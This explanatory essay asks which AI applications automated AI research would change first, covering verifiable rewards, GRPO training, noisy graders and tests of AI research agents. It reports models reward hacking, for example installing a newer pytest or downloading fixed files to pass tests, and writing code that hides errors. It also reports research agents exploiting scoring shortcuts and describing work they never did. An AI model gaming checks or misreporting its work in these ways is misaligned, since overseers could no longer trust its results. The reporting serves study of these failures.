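# Which applications of AI would automated AI research change first?

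## What does the question ask?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI. This includes proposing ideas for improving a model, writing the code to test them, running the experiments and judging the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the term to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, and reserves "full automation" for the case where AI systems drive the entire process. The leading companies now automate part of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code being added to its codebase in May 2026, while people still chose most of the goals.

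Most people will see automated AI research only through its products. Each product belongs to an application domain, a field of practical use such as software, tutoring, translation or counseling. If AI starts to improve AI faster than human researchers did, products in all these domains might improve at roughly the same pace, or those in a few domains might improve much faster than the rest. Which to expect depends a good deal on how people can tell whether a piece of AI work is good.

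### Work that a machine can check and work that people judge

A programmer who writes a small program to sort a shop's orders by date can also write tests that give it sample orders and check that they come back in the right sequence. A computer can run the tests in a moment, report pass or fail, and repeat this a million times without supervision. The tests are a verifier, a procedure that automatically checks whether an output is correct. When developers train a model by letting it make many attempts and adjusting it toward the ones that pass, the test result serves as a verifiable reward.

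A counseling session gives soft feedback, a signal that rests on human judgment, preference or delayed outcomes, with no automatic check. A man who has slept badly since his divorce may leave a session relieved and be no better a month later, or leave upset by a conversation that turns out to help. Any benefit may take weeks to show, and by then he may also have a new job or flat that could explain the improvement. In the meantime, the counselor gets signals such as the man's rating of the session or a supervisor's opinion of the transcript.

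In *Verifiability*, a short essay from November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explained the difference in terms of practice. An AI can practice a task if the setting is resettable (it can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process scores each attempt). The sorting program meets all three conditions. The counseling session meets none of them, because nobody can return the man to where he was at the start of the hour, each attempt takes an hour of a real person's time, and no automated process can score the result. A simulated client might meet the first two conditions but not the third, because someone would still have to judge whether the simulated man got better.

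What matters for training is how easy it is to check an answer, which is not quite the same as whether the question has a right answer. Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* gives two examples of the difference. Whether a certain chemical reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it out takes a laboratory. It is easy to check whether a poem fits a list of constraints, even though many different poems could fit them.

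Each domain also mixes tasks that are easy to check with tasks that are hard to check. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, pointed out that a computer can score code by running tests on it but cannot easily score the documentation written for people. In law, sorting requests by area of law has clear correct answers, but reasonable lawyers disagree about how to draft a filing. So "software is checkable" and "counseling is soft" describe most of the work in each domain, not all of it, and AI may well improve at a domain's checkable tasks while hardly improving at the rest.

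### Four meanings of "change first"

People who disagree about which domain will change first sometimes turn out to be talking about different things. At least four are in play.

On one reading, the application that changes first is the one where the best models' capabilities improve most over a given period. The answer then depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose models go from completing 50% of the tasks in one domain to 75%, and from 90% to 95% in another. The first domain gained five times as many percentage points, but the failure rate halved in both. Gains are even harder to compare across very different kinds of work. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin wished for evidence on whether models improve faster at clean tasks or at messy ones, then admitted it is a little unclear what "20% better" at one and "10%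 better" at the other would mean.

"Change first" could also mean being the first domain to reach a useful standard. That depends as much on where a domain starts and how high the standard is as on how fast AI improves. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work task from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that the work met the minimum standard without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. Across 41 models, 60% of outputs scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8 and 27% a 9, so the same models do most of this work or about a quarter of it, depending on which score counts as useful.

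A bar also hides progress below it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models from a span of three years on one task, reproducing a piece of research. The models improved steadily, and measuring partial progress would have shown the trend years before the ability seemed to appear. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, and the task itself would have looked uncheckable. A domain that seems stuck may therefore be improving but still below the bar.

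"First" can also mean first to be widely used. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates the invention of a method from the making of a product, and both of these from adoption (a person or firm decides to use the product) and diffusion (the wider social process by which use spreads). Wide use can mean that many people use a product or that they use it a lot. The paper cites a study in which 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

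Finally, the question could be about which domain would first see jobs change, either in what people do all day or in how many of them an employer needs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe much knowledge work as deciding, executing and delivering, with AI shrinking the executing part. A programmer who has less executing to do has a different job from before but may still be employed.

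A hypothetical year shows how much these can differ. Suppose professionals in each field score AI work out of 100 and accept anything that scores 80 or more.

| Domain | Score in January | Score in December | Weekly users | Workers whose jobs changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 30 | 75 | 5 million | 30% |
| Translation | 82 | 86 | 40 million | 10% |
| Counseling | 50 | 60 | 100 million | 1% |

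The table gives a different ranking for each of four meanings of "change first." Software gained the most (45 points, against 10 for counseling and 4 for translation). Translation passed the bar first, followed closely by software, with counseling well behind. The counseling chatbot has by far the most users, because it is free and available at all hours, and people use it without asking whether a professional would approve. Ranked by job changes, software comes first, then translation, then counseling.

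Something like this has happened outside the table too. In 2025 the big advances in AI were in mathematics and code, but when Narayanan and Kapoor looked for occupations with substantial job losses, the examples they gave were copywriters and translators. A year later they argued that software, for all the capability of its AI tools, had not seen the mass layoffs that many people expected. (The "and won't" in their title is a forecast, and plenty of people in the field would bet against it.)

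### Toner's two questions

Helen Toner's April 2025 essay shaped much of the current debate about which applications would change first. Toner, a policy researcher at CSET, was writing for readers outside the field about "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known ones, the o1 family, in September 2024. Developers trained these models heavily on mathematics and code, mainly because a computer can grade the answers, so the length of training depends on computing power rather than on how many human graders a company can pay.

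Toner drew two questions from this. In which fields besides mathematics and code can a computer grade answers to hard problems? And how far will gains in the automatically graded fields spread to everything else? She described the first as being about what developers can do at massive scale, and the second as being about what they do not need to do at that scale. She thought at least one of the two had to go well for AI to keep advancing rapidly.

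For the man who cannot sleep, the first question is whether anyone can build a grader for counseling that tracks whether clients recover. The second is whether a model that has practiced only on code becomes a better counselor anyway. This is plausible. Toner noted that reasoning models seem to have picked up general habits from their training, such as noticing a mistake and backtracking, or breaking a problem into smaller pieces, and such habits could be useful almost anywhere.

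Her own guess, in the middle, was that developers would find automatic grading for some further domains, but only for a small share of what people want from AI. The gains would then spread well enough that developers could train AI in the remaining domains with modest, hand-picked sets of examples (hundreds or thousands per domain). She left open how broad each domain would be. One set of examples might cover "be a personal assistant", or developers might need separate sets for booking a flight and scheduling a meeting, which would make covering the economy much slower.

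Toner was asking about AI progress in general. Automated research bears on both of her questions, since automated researchers could build graders and practice tasks in bulk, and might also discover training methods whose benefits spread further. Bulk production has already begun. At the CSET workshop in July 2025, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments, far more than one person could have made alone. There is much less evidence on the second question. Wiblin said in July 2026 that outsiders still did not know how large the spillovers were, and that the companies might know more from unpublished experiments.

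### The answers on offer

Some people expect AI to improve fastest in domains where results are easy to check. Karpathy argued that computers in the 1980s automated whatever people could specify, and that AI now automates whatever people can verify; progress on other tasks depends on spillover or on weaker methods such as imitation. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* applied this idea to software, predicting that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person years or even decades, provided they are easy and cheap to verify. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) does not think automating AI research would close the gap between these domains and others. He argues that models get good at what they can practice, and that even brilliant AI researchers would lack the records models need to practice most work outside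 coding, because those records do not exist until someone deploys AI in the real world and collects them.

The opposing answer is that general progress will improve AI in every domain. Toner described this position, without adopting it, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. On this view, AI will get good at whatever it is bad at because automated researchers will work on those weaknesses. Anthropic reported that every capability it can measure, including the "squishier" ones, has followed the same upward curve so far, and it expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to carry over to the rest of science. Its examples of squishier capabilities are code quality and success on open-ended, mostly technical tasks, which are quite different from counseling. Mertens and colleagues studied a much wider range of work, from management to community and social service, and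 found broad, gradual improvement with few sudden jumps. But they compared tasks by length, not by how easily a machine could check them, so their evidence bears on this dispute only indirectly. Experts at the CSET workshop disagreed on the same question. Some thought it self-evident that an AI able to do AI research would succeed at many other things, while others expected each new field to require costly data collection.

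A third camp holds that the order depends on the conditions for adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that this is true even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They give the example of electricity, whose benefits took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in factory productivity figures, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around the new motors. Anthropic expects much faster progress in the laboratory than they do, but it agrees in part, because even a more intelligent researcher would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

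The third answer is largely compatible with the other two. Whether checkable domains pull ahead or everything rises together is a dispute about capability, so it concerns the first two meanings of "change first", while adoption concerns the last two. But faster research can change the order of adoption even if it speeds up every domain equally. Suppose an AI tutor is six years away from being good enough and would then take one year to catch on, while an AI for reading hospital scans is one year away and would then need five years of trials and approvals. The hospital tool is adopted first, after six years rather than seven. If automated research triples the speed of progress in both, but trials and buying habits stay the same, the tutor takes three years and the hospital tool takes five years and four months, so the tutor is adopted first.

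## Why do automatically checkable tasks improve fastest?

The expectation that AI will improve faster at software than at counseling rests mostly on how reasoning models were trained. They practiced on tasks that a verifier can score, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### One round of training

A round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts with a prompt, such as a request for a program that sorts a shop's orders by date. The model answers the prompt several times, say eight. The eight programs differ because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The verifier runs its tests on each program and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

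Training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The usual method in open models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. It gives each attempt *i* in a group an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

The numerator is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose two of the eight programs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing program gets −0.58.

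In the last step, training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens in the two passing programs become more likely and the tokens in the six failing ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model. The next round uses new prompts and the slightly changed model.

This is a crude way to learn, because every token in a passing program gets the same credit, whether it belongs to the step that solved the problem or to a pointless detour. Such detours turn up in failing attempts too, so the misplaced credit mostly averages out, but this takes many rounds.

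If all eight programs fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A task is therefore useful for practice only while the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. With groups of 16 attempts and a 10% chance of success on each, 81% of groups contain at least one pass and one failure. That share falls to 15% at a 1% chance of success and to under 2% at 0.1%.

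(The division by the standard deviation has a side effect. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, points out, it enlarges the advantages on questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A single pass among 16 attempts scores +3.87. Some developers now leave the division out.)

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the method famous. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or more than five million attempts in total. It graded them with simple rules, comparing final answers with known ones or running code against test cases. The training included no worked human solutions, yet the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

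DeepSeek kept reward models, which predict human judgments, out of this part of the training because it had found that models learn to exploit them. It used them later to make the full R1 more helpful in general conversation, but only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, since longer training on them risked the same problem. It could train on the mathematics and code rewards for thousands of steps.

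*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes training steps with 1,568 prompts and 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 25,000 attempts per step, compared with 512 in DeepSeek's earlier training. Attempts average more than 110,000 tokens because the model works as an agent, using tools over many turns. A filter discards any group of 16 attempts that all passed or all failed. Coding makes up 68% of the tasks, and the rest are visual design, general tool use, cybersecurity and following long contexts. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage for its larger model, whose score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

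### Wei's five conditions

The AI researcher Jason Wei stated the idea as a general rule in a July 2025 post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

"Law" is too strong a word, because nobody has a unit for measuring verifiability. Wei's main evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he adds that a hard-to-verify benchmark would have trouble becoming popular. If so, popular benchmarks mostly leave out the tasks that could prove him wrong, and their results can't be used to tell whether AI would have done worse on those tasks.

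The post is more useful for its list of what makes a task verifiable. Wei names five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions, beyond passing or failing them.

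The sorting program easily meets the first condition, because anyone can see whether the March orders come before the April ones. In counseling, even trained people disagree about which responses are good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health messages after an extensive session to align their standards. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this to principled differences over what a good response is, which more alignment sessions would not remove.

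*Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026) found much the same with replies based on cognitive behavioral therapy. When experts were asked which reply they preferred, they agreed barely more often than chance (at most 0.123, where 0 is chance). Agreement was higher, though still not high, when they rated a single principle of the therapy (up to 0.43 on a related scale). So some parts of counseling may be easier to grade than the whole.

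The two domains differ even more in how quickly results arrive. A test run for the sorting program might take a minute at most. For counseling, students in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression in University Students* (Klos, Escoredo and colleagues, 2021) used a chatbot for eight weeks, which is long enough for 80,640 one-minute test runs in a row. A developer who waited for each round of outcomes before updating the model would make six or seven updates a year and would need 1,600 years to complete R1-Zero's 10,400 steps.

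A company can also do thousands of test runs at once on rented machines, whereas each counseling outcome needs a person. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with no treatment, with 185 adults in total across the three groups. *The Digital Mirror*, an article on generative AI in mental health care, describes a month-long trial with 210 patients. One training step at Xiaomi's scale would need as many people as 130 trials the size of Kuta's. Even with that many people, there would be no proper groups to compare, because GRPO needs many attempts at the same prompt and nobody can reset a counseling session.

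In practice, developers would train an AI counselor on a faster measure, such as a supervisor's opinion of the transcript or an AI's prediction of that opinion. This solves the problems of speed and scale but makes the grades less accurate, and accuracy is Wei's fourth condition.

### What a noisy grade does to learning

Suppose a grader misjudges 35% of answers. A perfect grader would give a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, but this one gives a right answer 0.65 on average and a wrong answer 0.35. The model learns from the expected gap between the two, which has shrunk from 1 to 0.3.

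Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the general formula. The training signal shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

where a false positive is a bad answer that the grader accepts and a false negative is a good answer that it rejects. At 35% for both, *J* is 0.3.

If two of the eight answers in a group are good, the grader will on average accept 1.3 of the good ones and 2.1 of the six bad ones, so most of the rewards go to bad answers. But each good answer is still more likely to earn a reward than each bad one, and over enough groups the difference adds up. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that errors mainly slow learning down while *J* is above zero. When *J* is zero, as it is for a grader that is wrong half the time, training favors neither good nor bad answers,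 and when *J* is below zero, training makes the model worse.

Experiments suggest that models can learn despite a lot of random grading error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best test score on programming tasks was 0.892 when 5% of grades were wrong in each direction, 0.869 at 30% and 0.851 at 40%, with one training run for each setting. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model scored 72% on a set of mathematics problems after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. But another model's performance in that experiment collapsed at 30%, so the error rate that training can tolerate depends on the model.

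The psychiatrists' errors were systematic, unlike the random errors in these experiments. If one psychiatrist consistently prefers replies that challenge the client and another prefers replies that reassure, training on the first one's ratings produces a model that challenges people. More training will not average out this preference and will only make the model better at pleasing that psychiatrist.

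Counseling arguably meets Wei's fifth condition better than the sorting program does. A symptom questionnaire gives a number, so it can show that one client improved a little and another a lot. A test suite for the sorting program usually gives only a pass or a failure, with no credit for clear code. To address this, Xiaomi has an AI grader compare the passing programs in a group and shift some of the credit toward the better ones. Other technical goals have a natural scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, gives the examples of making a program for graphics chips run faster and making a material conduct better.

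### Is checking really easier than doing?

Wei starts with tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as solving a sudoku. He admits that many tasks aren't like this. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but testing it takes years.

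Computer science has a purer example. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. This is less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because a customer who cannot tell whether a program will stop can ask for a simpler one. That works when the customer notices the difficulty, but it is little help against a program that looks simple and has a hidden fault.

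For training, though, a task can be hard to check as long as someone has worked out the answers in advance. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that without an answer key, checking an answer to a competition mathematics problem is almost as hard as solving the problem. With the key, a computer only has to compare two expressions. The grader uses the key while the model practices, and the hope is that the model will then do well on problems for which no key exists.

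Software has an unusual number of ready-made ways to check answers, because programmers create them in their ordinary work. Xiaomi builds many of its practice tasks from old bug fixes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The tests for each bug must fail before the human fix is applied and pass afterward, with the same results in all eight runs. For security tasks, Xiaomi uses a public collection of tens of thousands of confirmed bugs, each with a report of the type of crash it causes and where. The model has to write an input that triggers the bug, and the verifier accepts it only if the crash matches the reported type and location.

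AI agents do much of the work of building practice tasks. At Xiaomi, they write task descriptions, build simulated office software, and look for tests that are too strict or too lax. This is one way automated research could widen the gap between checkable tasks and others, since agents can turn old code into new practice tasks about as fast as a company can pay for the computing.

Counseling also produces transcripts and sometimes symptom scores, but no answer key. A developer might see from these records that a client slept better in the end, but not how he would have slept if the counselor had said something else in the third session. Thousands of such records could still teach the developer something, but they are much weaker evidence than a software test that fails before a fix and passes after it.

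Software's advantage also shrinks as tasks get longer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that the difficulty of checking what research and coding agents did often limits their training more than their raw ability does. A passing test is good evidence that a sorting function works, but much weaker evidence that three days of an agent's work left a large program in a state that other people can maintain.

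### Models can game the tests

Automatic tests are open to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of real software fixes. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a fix that was known to be wrong and still passed the tests. When language models were used to write better tests, 61.9% of those tests were defective because they rejected the correct fix. This suggests that automated researchers may struggle to supply reliable verifiers in bulk.

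The damage from a flaw in a grader depends mainly on whether the model can find the flaw and use it again. In one controlled experiment in the survey, researchers gave models arithmetic problems and a grader that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. A flaw that worked only half the time didn't cause this harm, because the model never learned to rely on it. In another experiment, models trained with leaky programming tests received inflated rewards, but their accuracy on new problems barely changed.

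Xiaomi's report gives an example of this from a large training run. The company asked its model to repair a bug in an old version of pytest, a popular testing tool. The model installed a newer version, where the bug was already fixed, and read the code to find the fix. This passes the tests, but it trains the model to look up answers, which will not help with a bug nobody has fixed yet. In other cases the model downloaded the repaired file or read the discussion where the original programmers had worked out the solution.

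To stop this, Xiaomi cut the practice environments off from the internet and deleted leftover files that gave away the answer. Then it had another AI agent search for remaining ways to cheat. The agent found many that nobody had noticed. Xiaomi closed them and repeated the search until the agent could not break any of the environments. During the final run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. That could still mean several hundred attempts with cheating in each step, and the figure includes only the cheating that the auditors caught.

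A model can also pass tests without cheating and still write bad code. When Xiaomi trained models on test results alone, they increasingly wrote code that hid errors instead of handling them and checked input data less strictly, because both make passing more likely. Training this way can raise scores while producing code that disappoints the people who have to work with it.

Test scores probably overstate how fast AI is improving at software, but not by enough to erase software's advantage over counseling, because gamed scores are easier to catch in software. An agent can make thousands of attempts overnight to game a test suite, and a programmer can rerun any that look suspicious. If a counseling chatbot learned that clients give high ratings to whoever agrees with them, it might take months of follow-up to discover that the clients were not getting better.

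### When every attempt fails

Some tasks may look impossible to train on only because today's models are so bad at them. If every attempt fails, even a perfect pass/fail verifier gives them all the same score, and GRPO can't improve the model without differences in score.

When a model fails every attempt at a task, the verifier is worth checking first. *K2-Horizon* describes tasks on which all four attempts scored zero. The most common cause of false zeros was that the reference solution and the verifier contained the same mistake, so the verifier accepted the wrong reference and rejected every correct answer. On another task the zeros were correct, because all four attempts divided by 1,000 in a unit conversion instead of multiplying.

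When the attempts really are bad, a finer score can reveal differences between them. One researcher gave 12 models three attempts each at reproducing the same experiment, and scored them against a list of 14 requirements. In the experiment, two programs argue over what digit an image shows, revealing one pixel at a time, and a judge that sees only six pixels decides who is right. Graded pass/fail, nearly every attempt failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onward.

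Among those failures, the versions by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but had small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents play as partners. A pass/fail verifier gives such a program the same zero as one that does nothing.

The same list could in principle serve for training. Suppose four attempts meet 3, 5, 5 and 9 of the 14 requirements. With a pass/fail reward, all four fail, so their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the reward is the number of requirements met, the GRPO formula gives advantages of −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and +1.61, and the model can learn from the differences between the attempts.

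The reproduction exercise only measured finished models, but *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested partial credit in training. The researchers first rewarded small models only for producing one exact line from a film. A model that produced the line 3.5% of the time before training reached 99.9%. Another that never produced it in 10,000 tries still never did after training. A third started at about 0.5% and reached only 10%, but when the researchers also gave credit for getting close to the line, it reached nearly 50%.

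Then they tried a single AIME problem, which their model solved 4% of the time. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised this to 10%, while training with partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92%. But this was only one problem, and the researchers knew its solution, so they could choose exactly the right steps to reward, which nobody can do for an open research question.

Partial credit can also lead a model to do only part of a task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which a computer can prove that a program meets its specification. A program earned some reward for building without errors, even if the proof failed. The model's average reward rose quickly, but the paper notes that this did not show the model had become better at writing programs whose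 proofs succeed.

This objection matters a good deal for research and long software projects, where a list of requirements or milestones can turn a hopeless task into one a model can practice. It matters less for counseling, because current chatbots already write fluent, varied replies that can be ranked. The psychiatrists would disagree about how to rank them, and a finer scale would not change that.

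## Which parts of AI research are automated so far?

AI research is a good first test of the idea that AI improves fastest at work a machine can check, because only some of the research can be checked that way. A computer can time a training program to see whether a change made it faster, but it can't score the decision about which program to write, and it may take months to learn whether that decision was good. If the idea is right, AI should take over work like speeding up programs well before work like deciding which ones to write.

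OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use coding agents, divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. The agents' output grew in all kinds of research work between January and August, and by mid-August they worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday. High-level planning remained a minimal share of their output. But these records only show what researchers chose to delegate. Researchers who like choosing experiments may keep doing it even if agents could do it for them, so tests of ability are better evidence of what agents can do.

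### Experiments with a fixed score

Anthropic gives every new model the same exercise: make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

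The newer model wasn't necessarily 17 times better at research, because speedups multiply. Four successive changes that each make a program 2.7 times as fast make it 53 times as fast overall, so the newer model may have found about four big improvements where the older one found one. That is still a large gain in under a year, on a task that meets all of Wei's conditions for easy checking.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude agents more freedom. Their agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. (People may one day face this problem themselves, if they have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.) The agents could invent and test any method they liked, and a remote program scored each one by the "performance gap recovered":

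$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. With a weak teacher at 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a student at 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

The experiment used small models, which had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap at best. Nine agents working in parallel recovered 97% within five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. The researchers had expected some of the agents' successful methods to fail.

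The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who were tuning old methods while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited attempts for scoring. The bigger doubt is whether the discoveries generalize. The agents' best method also worked on two new datasets, in mathematics and code, but a second method worked only on the mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect their implementation was partly at fault, since they tried only one way of drawing out the model's preferences. They also observed that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

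Some of those features were shortcuts. On the mathematics data, the agents found that the most common answer was often right, so they could score well without solving the problem the researchers cared about. On the code data, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and whether that model tended to be right. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extreme, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

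The agents also did better with some guidance, even though they had a clear score to aim at. When all nine started without it, they soon crowded into a few kinds of method. The group improved faster and reached a higher final score when each agent was given a different research direction to start with.

Training can cause a similar loss of variety. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) had a model propose research ideas, ran the experiments automatically and used the results as rewards for reinforcement learning. Training improved the average idea but not the best one, because the model converged on simple ideas.

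This is unsurprising given the method of training. Suppose one kind of idea gains 1 point nine times in ten, while another gains 20 points once in fifty tries. The first averages 0.9 points and the second only 0.4, so training will usually favor the first. A research lab would often prefer the second, since it can discard 49 failures and keep the one success. Software customers mostly want a program that works every time, so this problem matters much less for coding products than for research.

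### Choosing what to try next

The best evidence that AI is improving at research judgment comes from Anthropic's records of its own researchers at work. Anthropic found 129 moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, took a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to each point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

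These percentages do not show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. A fair comparison would also include the many moments when the researcher was right. The change from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models faced the same moments. But there were only 129 moments, so each percentage could easily be off by eight points, and the judge was also a Claude model.

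Anthropic also reports that the share of the most open-ended coding tasks Claude completes without needing correction rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little explanation, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Nobody had specified the steps, but it was easy to tell when the problem was solved because the jobs stopped crashing.

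It takes much longer to tell whether a whole research project is going well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resembles the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and rented processors for its experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

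The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only for logistics, such as passwords and a bug in the agent software. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the resulting papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

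The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled those the human authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small datasets, some of them made up for the purpose, and gave up as soon as the results were poor. The agent working on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of a certain kind could work, which one grader called "a huge leap".

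Both agents had AI reviewers read their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. In response, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, even though they needed to redesign the experiments. They finished with more than half of their credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can judge research better than it can do research, its judgments might serve as a training reward. But they admit they cannot tell whether the AI reviewers were perceptive, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

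The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The low scores probably don't depend on the choice of model, since a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. The same group had given the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections surprised them less than the engineering did.

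Newer models have improved at part of this work. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Scientists who had worked on the original papers chose the direction of each follow-up and listed the conditions it had to meet, which the agents could see. None of the 135 follow-ups met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that conflicted with its own records.

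The newest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, so it may have graded its own too leniently. Much of the check compares a paper with its code and logs, which a machine can do, so training should be able to reduce these failures quickly.

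In this study, the agents fell short even though scientists had already chosen the research direction, which suggests that AI has not yet mastered the execution of research. About half of the projects involved an exploratory question, such as when a method breaks down, so the agent had to decide which experiment would answer it. Execution involves many smaller choices like this, and agents handle them best when they get quick feedback.

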